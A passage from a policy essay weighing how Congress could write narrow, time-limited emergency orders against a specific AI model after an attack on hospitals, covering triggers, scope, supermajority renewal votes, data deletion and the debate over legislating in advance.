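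| Duration | 14 days, then 60 days for each vote of Congress, by Ackerman's rising majorities | Until the secretary withdraws it | The president, because the order continues if nobody acts |
| Reviewer | A federal court within seven days, and an independent investigator within 30 | The department that issued the order | The department, which judges its own evidence |
| End | Hospitals have repaired the flaw, the investigator clears the model, or time runs out | The model is no longer a threat | Whoever runs the programme, since the copies never disappear |

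The trigger requires only that the attackers used the model, because nobody could show within days that they would have failed without it. The investigator later examines whether they needed the model. The order ends if the investigator finds, for example, that the attackers got in with a stolen password and used the model only to translate a ransom note.

The triggers for emergency controls are easy to get wrong. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

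An emergency order's scope has to be something companies can apply. The June export controls failed this test because Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). A hosting site can find exact copies of a named model by their digital fingerprints and some altered copies by their descriptions, but it can't judge which other models are "similar". If an order covered those too, a cautious site would remove all its capable models, and the developers of closed models would gain their users. A narrow order should also exempt security teams, since investigators may need the model to understand the attack.

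Narrow controls seem politically possible. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported in July that the White House preferred bans on specific open models to a blanket ban.

How long emergency controls last depends most on what happens if Congress does nothing. A president can continue a national emergency without Congress, but the narrow order would end unless Congress acted. Gottheimer's bill has a similar default. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

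By the 195th day, the order would need 80 percent of each chamber, or 348 votes in the House and 80 in the Senate. Even the 60 percent stage would take 60 senators, four more than the Democrats will have in January, so neither party could keep the order going alone. A later Congress could repeal these thresholds by an ordinary majority, but it would have to do so openly.

The narrow order would end when the hospitals are safe, even if the model is still in circulation, because an order that lasted until the model disappeared would never end. Within 90 days of the order's expiry, officials would have to delete any records collected about people who were not suspects, along with any models trained on those records. By the same deadline, they would have to publish how many people and companies the order had affected.

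The order would not remove the attackers' own copies, so it could only make copycat attacks harder. Some officials would call that too little and ask for power to search devices. The law should require separate authorization from Congress for that power.

### Should Congress write the law now?

Critics of this approach fear that a ready-made emergency law would make emergencies seem normal. They argue that a president with a shutdown power will look for occasions to use it, and that each use will make the next less controversial. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in "Chaos and Rules" (2003) that officials facing a true catastrophe should sometimes break the law openly and then ask the public to approve or punish them, because emergency powers written into law tend to spread into ordinary life. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that repression rose more after terrorism where constitutions gave governments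 more discretion, which supports the critics' case, at least against loosely written laws.

Leicht replies that waiting is worse. He argues that when Congress has acted late and in reaction to events, it has often given the executive more power, as it did with the PATRIOT Act. He would rather have a less polished bill now than a better one after the next shock. The June shutdown strengthens his argument, because the government acted against Anthropic without any law written for the purpose. Presidents already have emergency powers over AI companies, and a new law could limit those powers.

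This reply works only if the law replaces the looser powers. The FRONTIER Act would replace them only for orders based on catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its emergency orders, and Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass it before the new members arrive in January. A law passed that quickly could have many of the faults of one written after an attack.
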